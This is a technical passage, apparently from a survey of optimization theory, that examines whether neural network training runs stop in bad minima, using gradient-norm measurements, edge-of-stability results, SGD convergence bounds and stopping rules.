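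If bad minima regularly trapped some of the runs, we would expect the results to fall into separate groups, as they did in the imitation experiment. The consistency is therefore evidence against large differences caused by unlucky starts. But as with the MNIST networks of Choromanska and colleagues, all the runs could have fallen short by a similar amount. The transformer of Makkuva and colleagues would also give consistent results if trained many times from small random weights.

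Models with similar accuracy can still make different predictions. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of larger models trained with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. This finding is not evidence of bad minima in the smaller models, because models with different predictions can have equally low losses.

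*Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of a problem in ordinary training. It examines Muon, an optimizer used to train some of the largest language models. Muon rescales the update to a whole weight matrix at once, which can leave some hidden units with much smaller updates than others. Those units then contribute less, which reduces their later updates further, until some hardly affect the output. Dewulf and colleagues also found such units in publicly released models, especially in the early layers.

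Aurora is an optimizer that gives the units updates of equal size. Models with 340 million and 1.1 billion weights reached a lower validation loss with Aurora than with Muon. The larger model also scored 9.1 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Training with Muon had therefore left room for improvement that the loss curve alone would not have shown.

The problem may depend on how a model is built and trained. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found few dead units in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. It suggests this is because they use SiLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that still passes some gradient when its input is negative. But the models Dewulf and colleagues trained also used SiLU, so a smooth activation does not prevent the problem with every optimizer.

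Weak units don't prove that a network is at a bad minimum, because gradient descent may still have been able to lower the loss when training ended. To show that a language model was at a bad minimum, researchers would need to find other weights for the same network with a much lower training loss, and show that the original weights were at a minimum. The comparison with Aurora provides some evidence that better weights exist, but showing that the original weights were at a minimum takes too much computation for networks of this size.

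## Whether a stopped run is near a minimum

Proving that a large network has reached a minimum takes a lot of computation, but a single measurement can show that it has not. If the gradient norm over the full training set is still clearly above zero when a run stops, the run was not at a critical point, and so not in a bad minimum. A norm close to zero does not prove that the run reached a minimum, because gradients are also small near saddles and on plateaus.

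The test can mislead when the loss has sharp corners, as it can with ReLUs. The function |w| has its minimum at zero, but its slope is 1 or −1 at every other point, however close to zero.

### What the length of the gradient can show

No standard threshold defines when a gradient is close to zero, so researchers choose a cutoff ε and call a point an approximate critical point if its gradient is shorter than ε. A suitable cutoff is hard to choose because the gradient depends on the scale of the weights. If a normalization layer follows a layer of weights, doubling those weights leaves the network's output unchanged but halves their gradient. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026) counts a point as critical once the gradient is below 0.1 percent of its starting length. A point can meet this criterion and still have most of the distance to a minimum left to cover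 in a direction of low curvature.

The gradient can also be close to zero near a saddle. In *Flatland* (2026), some runs with large learning rates stalled where the gradient was almost zero and the Hessian had both positive and negative eigenvalues. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) gives a theoretical example in which a simplified transformer must predict each symbol from several earlier ones. If the transformer uses only the most recent of these, it has learned just part of the task, but its gradient can be nearly zero.

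A large gradient does not mean that the nearest minimum is far away. On the parabola 100w², the gradient at w = 0.01 is 2, but the loss is only 0.01 above its minimum. Measuring the gradient can therefore show that the weights were not at a critical point, but not how far away one was.

### Why the gradient of one batch will not do

Training computes a batch gradient at every step, so that is what engineers usually log. On average, its squared length is:

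‖∇L‖² + σ²/B

The first term is the squared length of the full gradient. In the second, σ² is the variance of the gradient across examples, and B is the batch size. This noise term stays above zero even at an exact minimum, unless every example's gradient is zero there.

In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) estimated the length of the gradient for ResNet-101, a deep image network trained on ImageNet, using different numbers of photographs. The estimate was 2.68 with a few hundred photographs, fell as they added more, and levelled off at about 0.70 with more than 100,000. Noise therefore made up about 93 percent of the squared length in the smallest batches.

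In layers followed by normalization, the training settings also affect the length of the batch gradient. The gradient in such a layer is at right angles to the weights, so every step makes the weights slightly longer, while weight decay makes them shorter. Defazio shows that the two effects balance when:

(length of batch gradient) / (length of weights) = √(2λ/η)

Here λ is the strength of the weight decay. With λ = 0.0001, the ratio is 0.045 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.45 at a learning rate of 0.001. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet at a constant learning rate, the layers started with different ratios but soon approached the predicted one and stayed there. The formula does not depend on how close the network is to a minimum.

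### Networks that only looked stuck

The first studies of whether networks were really stuck did not measure gradients. Breuel mapped 100 MNIST networks, each with one hidden layer of 100 units, by comparing their outputs on 1,000 test images. He used outputs because weights are hard to compare between networks, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the outputs. The networks seemed caught in separate minima, but all were still moving towards a common region. The two networks he trained until epoch 500 misclassified about 0.15 percent of the training images by then and were still learning, though more and more slowly.

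Breuel's tentative explanation is that a network learns many nearly separate subtasks at different speeds. The weights that distinguish a 4 from a 9 have little to do with those that distinguish a 0 from an 8, and a subtask with few relevant examples progresses slowly. He illustrated this with 1,000 weights that should all shrink to zero. Each step picks one weight and multiplies it by 0.9, and the chance of picking weight i is proportional to 1/i. After 10,000 steps, the procedure will have picked the first weight about 1,300 times and the last about once, so training can go on for a very long time without meeting any obstacle.

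The evidence is limited to one easy dataset, and changing outputs do not show whether a minimum is near. Breuel also notes that very small networks get stuck in local minima on problems like XOR, which agrees with the experiments of Świrszcz and colleagues.

Lipton tracked the 819,557 weights of an MNIST network, which kept moving even though the network made no training errors by epoch 100. Two directions accounted for 81 percent of the variation along the 200-epoch path, and ten directions for 96 percent. A long random walk in many dimensions would give about 76 and 94 percent, so these figures don't show whether the slope of the loss or the noise was moving the weights.

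A classifier that gets every training example right can still lower the cross-entropy by becoming more confident, so without weight decay its gradient cannot be zero and it cannot be at a critical point. Lipton did use weight decay, so this argument doesn't show whether his network was at a critical point, but a network with no training errors could not have been at a seriously bad minimum anyway. He suggested that weights might reach a critical point on harder data, which a network cannot fit perfectly.

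### Gradients on four datasets

Later measurements on harder data mostly went against this suggestion. Tran and colleagues trained networks on two image datasets and two text datasets, using SGD with momentum and AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate weight decay step. They computed the gradients from all the training images for the image networks and from 100,000 examples at a time for the language models.

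| Training data | Network | Gradient during training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Fell with both optimizers |
| C4 (web text) | BERT, 110 million weights | Fell with AdamW |
| The Pile (mixed text) | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Hardly fell |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Rose |

Since training still progressed on GPT-2 and ImageNet, Tran and colleagues conclude that a small gradient may be the wrong criterion for convergence in practice. They also read the gradient's rise on ImageNet as a sign that the weights were moving further from a critical point, but the gradient can also grow just because the weights in normalized layers shrink.

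The gradient was close to zero on CIFAR-10 because the network fit every example almost perfectly, which makes each example's gradient and their average small. The low loss alone would have ruled out a bad minimum there. On GPT-2 and ImageNet, the loss can't rule one out, but the gradient stayed large, so those runs had not reached a minimum of any kind.

Tran and colleagues also compared each step with the gradient of a fresh batch at the new position. In almost every experiment with a deep network, going further in the same direction would on average have increased the loss. The steps were overshooting, as if the weights were bouncing between the walls of a narrow ravine. GPT-2 on the Pile was an exception until they shuffled the data.

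### The edge of stability

Overshooting is common even without gradient noise. Gradient descent with learning rate η cannot normally settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η, as the parabola in the introduction showed. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) used the full gradient at every step and tracked the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The sharpness usually rose to 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value. The loss then went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods.

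For example, with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness rose to 200 and stayed near there. Lowering the learning rate to 2/300 made the sharpness immediately rise again until it levelled off near 300, so the higher learning rate had been limiting it.

A small enough learning rate avoids this regime but makes training very slow. Cohen and colleagues simulated training a VGG, another image network, on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, and its sharpness peaked at 2,227.6. To stay below the threshold, gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps to reach 99 percent training accuracy. With a learning rate of 0.16, it took 329 steps.

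*Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* proves, under mild technical assumptions, that for almost all starting weights, gradient descent with learning rate η does not converge to a point where the loss has a curvature above 2/η. This can keep a run out of some bad minima. For example, the bad minimum that Goldblum and colleagues built from a linear classifier had a curvature of about 113,600, so plain gradient descent could settle there only with a learning rate below about 0.00002.

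With SGD, the sharpness levels off below 2/η, if it levels off at all. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) measured the curvature of each batch's own loss in the direction of that batch's gradient, and found that an average of these values over batches rose to 2/η and hovered there. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) offers an explanation of why the ordinary sharpness stays lower.

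Andreyev and Beneventano also describe a way to tell why the weights are still moving, which is to raise the learning rate or use smaller batches. If only noise is moving the weights around a critical point, they swing more widely but soon settle into a stable range. If curvature is the limit, the weights shoot out of the valley and the loss spikes. The logs from a stopped run are not enough to tell the two cases apart, but a short continuation might be.

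### A steady loss without settled weights

In the ImageNet runs of Zhang and colleagues, the loss levelled off during each period of constant learning rate, but the full gradient kept roughly the same length. They considered whether the runs were too short or the learning rates too high. A 300-epoch run at a constant learning rate of 0.01 made no clear progress after about epoch 50, and its gradient didn't shrink. Smaller learning rates gave larger gradients. Transformer-XL, a language model, behaved similarly, and its loss has no sharp corners that could explain the result. The gradient approached zero only on CIFAR-10.

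A one-weight example shows how the loss can stop falling before gradient descent reaches a minimum. The loss 1 − cos(w) has a minimum at w = 0, where its curvature is 1. With a learning rate of 2.5, gradient descent cannot settle there because the curvature is greater than 2/2.5 = 0.8. The weight ends up jumping between about 1.13 and −1.13, on either side of the minimum, while the loss stays at 0.57 and the length of the gradient at 0.90.

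If we had many copies of this weight, half at each position, every copy would move at the next step, but half would still be at each position. An invariant measure is a distribution that a step leaves unchanged. Zhang and colleagues propose that the weights of large networks converge to such a distribution. The weights keep moving, but the distribution of places they visit stops changing, so the average loss does too.

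They proved that, for networks with weight decay and suitable starting weights, the average change in loss per step shrinks towards zero even if the gradient does not. The theorem doesn't establish whether the loss ends up high or low. They also proved that if the weights keep moving among points that aren't critical, a small enough learning rate will lower the expected loss at the next step. In the example, one step from 1.13 with a learning rate of 1 reduces the loss from 0.57 to 0.03. A flat loss curve at a constant learning rate is therefore weak evidence that further training can't lower the loss.

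Gradient noise can have the same effect. In the introduction's problem with two training examples, the average loss levels off at 1.11. The full gradient then typically has a length of about 0.67, although the weight is usually only about a third of a unit from the minimum.

Some networks trained with weight decay may have no critical point to reach. If a normalization layer follows a layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's weights is perpendicular to them, while the gradient of the weight decay term is parallel to them, so the two cannot cancel. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* uses this to show that the loss with weight decay included has no critical point unless those weights are zero. Real networks add a small constant inside the normalization, which allows critical points, but these are extremely sharp.

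### Searches that miss critical points

Frye and colleagues explain why direct searches for critical points, like those of Dauphin and colleagues, often end elsewhere. In their example, the loss has this slope along one weight x:

x³ − 6x + 9

The slope is zero only at the minimum, x = −3. Suppose a search starts at x = 3, where the slope is 18, and tries to minimize the slope. It can stop at x = 1.41, where the slope is 3.3 and any small move increases it. Gradient descent would continue from there down to the minimum.

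They ran 100 searches on a small network trained to reproduce MNIST images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. Only 14 percent ended at likely critical points, 28 percent ended in regions like the one in the example, and the rest ended in neither. One search stopped in such a region with a gradient of about 0.0045, smaller than any they saw when training the network normally. With a cutoff based on normal training, that stopping point would have counted as a critical point.

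The choice of cutoff can change the conclusion. On a linear network, whose critical points are known exactly, the searches found the correct relation between loss and negative eigenvalues with a strict cutoff, but a loose cutoff gave a relation that was far from correct. On the nonlinear network, points that were mostly not critical reproduced the pattern that Dauphin and colleagues had reported. Frye and colleagues also found a bad minimum in a large network trained on 50 randomly labelled images, but this does not show that SGD would find one.

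### Language models since 2025

*Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models* (2024) points out that large language models have billions of training examples, so the full gradient is unavailable and has to be estimated from a batch. A batch large enough to give a good estimate at the start may be too small later. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) moved the weights of OLMo 2 models, a family of open language models, away from their starting values in random directions and found that gradient noise grew with distance. Training does not move the weights in random directions, so the growth during a real run could differ.

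The batch gradients of language models can be very small while there is still much to learn. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) derives an upper bound on their length that, under certain assumptions, shrinks as the batch grows. Very small gradients can evidently still improve a model. In the paper's largest experiment, SGD trained a model with 7 billion weights at a learning rate of 300, with limits on unusually large gradients, and the final validation loss was only about 2.3 percent above Adam's.

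A growing gradient can be just as misleading. In the language model whose gradient more than doubled late in training, Defazio changed the weight decay so that it no longer interacted with the learning-rate schedule. The change removed most of the rise and lowered the loss.

The best recent evidence on large models concerns curvature. Computing the sharpness takes so much computation that most studies had used networks with around 10 million weights. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the smallest learning rate at which the next step would increase the loss. They divided 2 by that rate to get what they call the critical sharpness, which usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

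In small GPT-style models, this measure of sharpness stayed just below the edge of stability while the learning rate was constant, then rose as the learning rate fell. Kalra and colleagues also found rising sharpness in checkpoints of a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. A model stopped before its learning rate falls is therefore probably still bouncing across steep directions, and lowering the learning rate lets it settle deeper into the same valley. The measurements don't show how low that valley is compared with others.

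### Consequences for the three views

These results support part of the first view, that engineers can judge a network without knowing where its weights will end up. Chandramoorthy and colleagues trained four VGG networks on CIFAR-10 at a constant learning rate. The weights took very different paths, but test accuracy settled into the same range in all four.

The argument from overfitting is less convincing for language models. If a model sees each text only once, the gradient on the training data is close to the gradient on new text. A full gradient well above zero then means that predictions on new text could still improve, and stopping makes sense only if the improvement would take too much compute.

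People who hold the second view can point out that the runs on GPT-2 and ImageNet were not at rest in bad minima, and that large learning rates keep training out of very sharp ones. But some of their other evidence now looks weaker, because the searches for critical points often didn't find any, and many runs never reach the kinds of points that the theorems classify.

For the third view, a flat loss curve is no longer good evidence of a bad minimum. But a run with large gradients may still be near one, because weights can circle a bad minimum without settling in it. In the example with the loss 1 − cos(w), adding a constant to the loss would turn a good minimum into a bad one without changing the gradient or the jumps. To find out which kind of minimum a stopped run was near, someone would have to lower the learning rate and continue training until the gradient was small. The number of steps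 this takes depends on how fast SGD converges.

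## How slowly SGD converges and what can be checked

How fast SGD converges depends on the shape of the loss. For some shapes, theorists can prove that it converges within a practical number of steps, but the general guarantees that cover neural network losses hold only after far more steps than anyone could run.

### Rates for three kinds of loss

A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Every local minimum of such a loss is also a global minimum. The loss is strongly convex if it also curves upwards by at least some fixed amount at every point and in every direction.

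On a strongly convex loss, with a suitable schedule of falling learning rates, the expected gap between SGD's loss after T steps and the lowest possible loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T. *On SGD's Failure in Practice* (Patel, 2017) cites a bound of this kind that also grows with the square of the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. In the earlier least-squares example, with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, that square is 10,000.

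If the loss is convex but may have flat stretches, the guaranteed gap to the minimum loss after T steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, so guaranteeing a gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps. If training starts one unit from the minimum and the gradient noise has a variance of 1, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after roughly 40,000 steps and at most 0.001 after roughly 4 million.

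A non-convex loss can have critical points at any value, and no known method finds its global minimum efficiently in every case. Theorists therefore settle for proving that the gradient becomes small. Ghadimi and Lan (2013) proved that the squared length of the gradient, averaged over a run of T steps, shrinks in proportion to 1/√T (*Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*). At this rate, making the gradient ten times shorter takes 10,000 times as many steps, because its squared length must shrink by a factor of 100.

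### Where the fourth power comes from

The calculation depends on three numbers. One of them is usually called L, so the training loss is F(w) here.

- The initial loss gap Δ is the difference between the loss at the start and the lowest possible loss.
- The smoothness L limits how fast the gradient can change. If the weights move a distance r, the gradient changes by at most L · r, so the curvature never exceeds L.
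- The gradient variance σ² is an upper limit on the expected squared distance between the batch gradient g and the full gradient ∇F.

A loss with smoothness L never rises above a certain parabola that touches it at the current weights. For a move from w to v, this means:

F(v) ≤ F(w) + ∇F(w) · (v − w) + (L/2) · ‖v − w‖²

A step of SGD moves the weights to v = w − ηg. On average over all possible batches, g equals ∇F(w), and its squared length is at most ‖∇F(w)‖² + σ². The inequality becomes:

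expected F(v) ≤ F(w) − (η − Lη²/2) · ‖∇F(w)‖² + Lη²σ²/2

If the learning rate η is at most 1/L, the bracket is at least η/2. Each step therefore lowers the expected loss by at least (η/2) · ‖∇F(w)‖², less Lη²σ²/2 for the noise. The loss cannot fall by more than Δ in total, so adding up T steps and dividing by ηT/2 gives:

average ‖∇F‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + Lησ²

The noise term, Lησ², does not depend on T, so at a fixed learning rate, more training cannot bring the bound below it. In the introduction's problem with two training examples, L is 2, σ² is 4 and η is 0.1, so the noise term is 0.8. The actual squared gradient in that problem levels off at an average of about 0.44.

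A lower learning rate reduces the noise term but increases the other one. Their sum is smallest when η = √(2Δ/(LTσ²)), which makes it √(8ΔLσ²/T). Setting this equal to ε² gives the number of steps that guarantees a typical gradient length of ε:

T = 8ΔLσ²/ε⁴

Suppose that Δ = 2, L = 10 and σ² = 1. These values are illustrative and do not come from a real network.

| Target gradient length ε | Learning rate | Steps | Time at ten steps a second |
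|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 1.6 million | About two days |
| 0.03 | 0.000045 | 200 million | Over seven months |
| 0.01 | 0.000005 | 16 billion | About fifty years |

The learning rate η has to fall in proportion to ε² to limit the noise. When the gradient has length ε, each step lowers the loss by only about ηε², which is proportional to ε⁴. For ε = 0.01, the decrease is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per step, before accounting for noise.

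Larger batches reduce the variance, and with it the number of steps, but each step takes more computation. If σ² = 1 is the variance for single examples, a batch of 100 cuts the 16 billion steps to 160 million but still requires 16 billion example gradients. Exact gradient descent has no noise and needs at most 2ΔL/ε² steps, or 400,000. With 50,000 training examples, that is 20 billion example gradients, so it saves no computation here. Parallel hardware can reduce the running time in either case, but not the total computation.

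### The last step has no such guarantee

The bound applies to an average over the run, but engineers usually want to know about the final weights. Ghadimi and Lan's method therefore returns the weights from a randomly chosen step. The chance that the gradient at that step is longer than 2ε is at most one in four.

Drori and Shamir (2019), in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points with Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that no comparable guarantee can hold for the last step if it must apply to losses with any number of weights. Their example without noise needs only one weight, with a loss that is flat on the left, rises smoothly and is flat again on the right. If training starts far enough to either side, the gradient is zero and the weight never moves. The final position changes continuously with the starting position, so for any planned number of steps, some start puts the weight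 exactly halfway up the slope at the last step, where the gradient is 1. With noise, the same argument works if the loss has enough weights, because at least one of them then gets very little of the noise.

Runs that end like this may be rare. *Demystifying the Myths and Legends of Nonconvex Convergence of SGD* (2023) proves that some of the final steps of a run have small gradients if the budget is large enough, though the engineer would still have to find out which ones.

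### Can a better method avoid the fourth power?

Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* that, without further assumptions, any method that relies on noisy gradients needs at least c · ΔLσ²/ε⁴ of them for some losses, where c is a constant. SGD's guarantee has the same form, so no such method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

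The worst-case loss links the weights in a chain, so the gradient gives no information about a weight until the method has moved the one before it. Even then, noise hides that information in all but about one of every σ²/ε² batches. The gradient stays large until the method has moved roughly ΔL/ε² weights in order, so the method needs about ΔLσ²/ε⁴ batches in total, which accounts for the fourth power of ε.

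The constant c in this proof is tiny, about 1 in 62 million in the version for a class of methods that includes SGD. For the example with ε = 0.01, the theorem rules out success only in the first 32 steps or so, so it doesn't help an engineer decide how long to train.

Drori and Shamir's lower bound covers only SGD and closely related methods, but its constant is much better. The bound is about ΔLσ²/(4ε⁴), or 500 million steps in the example. They prove it with a loss that has the same gentle slope at every point SGD visits. The noise in each step pushes the weights in a new direction, where the loss is slightly higher but the gradient is unchanged, so the construction needs a separate weight for every step. They also give an upper bound with a 2 in place of the 8, so the worst-case number of steps for ε = 0.01 is between 500 million and 4 billion.

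Extra assumptions can lower the exponent. If each batch's gradient changes smoothly with the weights, a method that evaluates each batch at two settings of the weights can reach ε⁻³, because it can use the difference between the two gradients to cancel much of the noise. At this rate, making the gradient ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as many steps instead of 10,000. If the Hessian also changes smoothly, a version of SGD with added noise and restarts reaches ε⁻³·⁵ with one evaluation per batch.

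For convex losses, special methods need only about ε⁻² gradient evaluations to reach a point where the gradient is shorter than ε. But Drori and Shamir found convex quadratic losses on which plain SGD with standard learning-rate schedules still needs about ε⁻⁴ steps. This is compatible with the faster rate for strongly convex losses, because the constant in that rate grows without limit as the smallest curvature approaches zero.

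### Do the bounds describe real training?

A lower bound proves that hard losses exist, but the losses of neural networks may not be among them. The upper bound is a worst-case guarantee, and training may finish much sooner, so the fifty years in the example are not a forecast.

The assumptions are also doubtful. The gradient of a ReLU network's loss jumps at sharp corners, so no finite L exists there. Tran and colleagues estimated smoothness from the change in a batch's gradient between consecutive steps, and often got values between 1,000 and 1,000,000. With L = 1,000 in the example, the guarantee for ε = 0.1 would require 160 million steps instead of 1.6 million. The estimates also rose when the learning rate fell, so L is not a fixed property that an engineer could measure before choosing a learning rate.

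The derivation also attributes progress to downhill steps, so it doesn't explain how training made progress in the runs where Tran and colleagues found that steps overshot.

Real losses may also be easier than the worst case. In another test, Tran and colleagues used the final weights of an earlier run as a reference point. They compared two sums over a new run:

ratio = sum of ∇F(w_t) · (w_t − w_ref) / sum of [F(w_t) − F(w_ref)]

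For a convex loss, the ratio is at least 1. If the ratio is between 0 and 1, the proof for convex losses still works, but the bound is worse by a factor of one over the ratio. The ratio stayed above 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.1 for BERT, so the convex rate could explain why those runs approached the loss of the reference point. The ratio was negative for GPT-2, and ImageNet showed a similar lack of convexity, so the argument fails for these runs, whose gradients had also stayed large.

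SGD can converge very slowly even on an easy loss. Patel tested SGD on a linear regression with 100 weights and the same curvature in every direction. The labels contained random errors between -5 and 5, and the learning rate at step k was 1/k^p. The table shows the average distance from the true weights after 100 million examples. "With restarts" means the learning rate returned to its initial value several times during the run.

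| Method | Single schedule | With restarts |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, p = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| SGD, p = 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| SGD, p = 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| SGD, p = 1 | 467 | 118 |
| Exact least squares | 0.03 | – |

The schedule with p = 1 satisfies the usual conditions for convergence, but its learning rates add up to only about 19 over 100 million steps. Each step reduces the expected distance to the minimum by a fraction equal to a hundredth of the learning rate, so the weights cover only about a sixth of the way. Doubling the length of the run would bring them less than 1 percent closer. This loss has only one minimum and the weights are still far from it, though an engineer might mistake the flat curve for a sign of a local minimum. Restarts helped because the schedule had caused the slow progress.

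### When the minimum lies at infinity

When the training data are linearly separable, the cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier has no minimum and can keep falling as the weights grow. Two classes are linearly separable if some weighted sum of the inputs is positive for every example of one class and negative for every example of the other.

The one-weight loss log(1 + e^(−w)) from the introduction shows how slow this growth is. Under gradient flow from w = 0, w is close to log t after a long time t, while the loss and the gradient are close to 1/t. At t = 1,000, w is about 6.9 and the loss is about 0.001. At t = 1,000,000, the loss is a thousand times smaller, but w has only doubled to 13.8.

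With more than one weight, the direction of the weights determines which examples the classifier gets right, and their overall size determines its confidence. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction converges to the maximum-margin separator. The margin is the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest training example. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that classifiers with a large margin have guarantees on new data, whereas some other directions that fit the training data generalize badly.

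The remaining error shrinks roughly as 1/log t. Halving it means squaring the number of training steps, from 1,000 to a million, and halving it again takes a trillion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes gradient descent late in training as mostly lengthening the weights and only slowly turning them. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for linear models with an exponential loss, taking larger steps to make up for the vanishing gradient improves the rate to log(t)/√t.

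Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow turning helps explain why further training can be useful after the training error reaches zero, even if the validation loss is rising. Overconfidence alone can cause such a rise.

In the one-weight example, the gradient falls below 0.01 at about t = 100. There is no minimum nearby, and no bad minimum either, because the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero. The proof by Soudry and colleagues covers linear classifiers and, under restrictive conditions, a single layer of a deep network. Weight decay changes the result because its penalty on large weights gives the combined loss a minimum at finite weights.

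### Rules that stop at a small gradient

Ghadimi and Lan proposed a way to choose a point with a small gradient. The engineer runs SGD several times, picks a random step from each run, estimates the gradient at each of these points from a fresh sample, and keeps the point with the smallest estimated gradient. At each point, the squared length of the true gradient has at least an even chance of being no more than twice the bound. With eight runs, the chance that all eight points exceed twice the bound is at most 1 in 256. This requires eight full runs and the extra samples.

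A stopping rule applied to a single run has to rely on noisy evidence. Patel (2020), in *Stopping Criteria for, and Strong Convergence of, Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analyses two such rules. The first estimates the full gradient from a sample and ends the run when the estimate has a small enough norm. The second ends the run when a large enough share of the sampled examples have individual gradients with small norms.

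The vote can fail to stop training even at a critical point. In the introduction's problem with two training examples, the individual gradients at the minimum are −2 and 2. Neither is small, so the vote never ends the run.

A stopping rule that waits for a series of short gradients also needs more than a falling chance of long ones. If the chance of a long gradient at check k is 1/k and the checks are independent, that chance falls towards zero, but long gradients still occur infinitely often. The rule's checks could happen to fall when the gradient is long. Patel therefore proved the stronger result that, for a broad class of non-convex losses and suitably falling learning rates, the gradient goes to zero with probability one.

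Earlier stopping rules had narrower uses. Some were meant to detect when the weights were probably close to a strict minimum, which mostly limits them to strongly convex losses. Others tested whether the weights had settled into a stable distribution. Patel objects that such a distribution need not exist for a non-convex loss, and that a single run is unreliable evidence of one.

Patel's results limit how often the rules miss a point where the gradient is small. They do not give a useful limit on how often the rules stop while the gradient is still large, because that would require stronger assumptions about the noise. The second error matters more here, since it would make an unfinished run look as if it had reached a critical point.

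None of these rules uses validation data, but *Bounding the expected run-time of nonconvex optimization with early stopping* (Flynn, Yu and colleagues, 2020) studies one that does. Every m steps, the rule computes the gradient of the validation loss and ends the run if the gradient's norm is at most ε. This is stricter than waiting for the validation error to stop improving, which can happen while the gradients of the training and validation losses are both large.

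Let D be an upper limit on the distance between the training gradient and the validation gradient at any weights. Flynn and colleagues derive D from how different the two data sets are and how sensitive the gradient is to changes in the data. They proved that if ε² is greater than 2D² and the learning rate is suitable, the expected number of steps before the rule ends the run is finite. One choice of learning rate gives a bound of approximately:

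16ΔLσ²m² / (ε²/2 − D²)²

The table applies it to the earlier values of Δ = 2, L = 10 and σ² = 1, with ε = 0.1.

| Distance between gradients D | Steps between checks m | Bound on expected steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 13 million |
| 0.05 | 1 | 51 million |
| 0.05 | 100 | 512 billion |
| 0.08 | Any | No guarantee |

Checking a hundred times less often makes the bound 10,000 times larger. This may reflect a weakness in the proof rather than a real delay, and Flynn and colleagues leave the question open. Checking at every step would avoid the problem, but each check requires a pass through the validation set.

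When the rule stops the run, the training gradient is at most ε + D, which is 0.15 in the second row. This bound doesn't rule out a saddle point or a plateau.

### What it would take to show a bad minimum

Measuring the gradient at the point where a run stopped takes less compute than any other check. The average of n example gradients typically differs from the full gradient by σ/√n. With σ² = 1, getting the typical error down to 0.01 takes 10,000 examples, far fewer than the 16 billion steps that guarantee a gradient of that length. Researchers could therefore measure the gradients of large networks that they couldn't train to convergence.

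If the gradient is still too large, the engineer has to continue training, and the bounds give no practical limit on how long that will take. If it is small, the engineer next checks whether a local minimum is nearby. A clearly negative eigenvalue of the Hessian at a critical point rules out a minimum there, and software can look for such an eigenvalue without computing the whole Hessian. It can calculate how the gradient changes along a given direction with about as much computation as a few ordinary gradients, then use the result to search for a direction of negative curvature.

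Confirming a minimum is harder. The gradient of a real run is never exactly zero, so the engineer has to show that it would reach zero at a nearby point. If the slope at a point on a parabola is 0.001, the minimum is 0.1 away when the curvature is 0.01, but 1,000 away when the curvature is one millionth. A network's loss is unlikely to keep the shape of a parabola over a distance of 1,000.

In directions with zero curvature, the Hessian gives no answer at all. Consider this loss near the point where both weights are zero:

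w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + q · w₁² · w₂²

The gradient and every entry of the Hessian are zero there, whatever the value of q. If q is −1, every small move raises the loss, so the point is a minimum. If q is −3, changing only one weight raises the loss, but changing both by the same amount s changes the loss by 2s⁴ − 3s⁴ = −s⁴, so the point is not a minimum even though the Hessian is the same.

With more weights, the loss may fall only when a particular group of them moves together in the right proportions. Fifty weights have about 10¹⁵ possible groups. Deciding whether losses of this kind have a minimum at zero is NP-hard, so no known method can do it for every such loss in time that grows as a fixed power of the number of weights. Arjevani and colleagues therefore call even testing for a local minimum intractable in general.

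That is also a worst-case result, and particular networks can be easier to check. Some flat directions come from known symmetries, such as the rescaling of ReLU weights described in the introduction. In the five-point example, a short argument about the inactive unit answers the question without using the Hessian. But large networks have many other eigenvalues close to zero, and nobody has a similar argument for most of them.

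To show that a confirmed local minimum is bad, one also needs a reference loss, which is a much lower training loss that the same network can reach on the same data. If the optimizer also minimizes a penalty such as weight decay, the comparison must include that penalty. The reference can come from another run, from weights constructed by hand, or from knowledge of how the data arose, as with the sequences that Makkuva and colleagues used. A loss predicted from other runs is a weaker reference, because nobody has found weights that reach it.

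The reference weights don't have to be at a minimum, so this check can be easier than confirming that the original weights were at one. One run with a much lower loss is enough, but similar losses in many runs don't show that a lower loss is impossible.

The table compares the sigmoid network of Świrszcz and colleagues, described earlier, with a language model of 7 billion weights.

| Task | 9 weights, 10 examples | 7 billion weights |
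|---|---|---|
| Measure the gradient now | Use all ten examples | Estimate it from a large sample |
| Reach a small gradient | Extra steps cost almost nothing | Continue training for an unknown time |
| Confirm a local minimum | Compute all nine eigenvalues, which are positive | The Hessian has 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, and many eigenvalues are probably close to zero |
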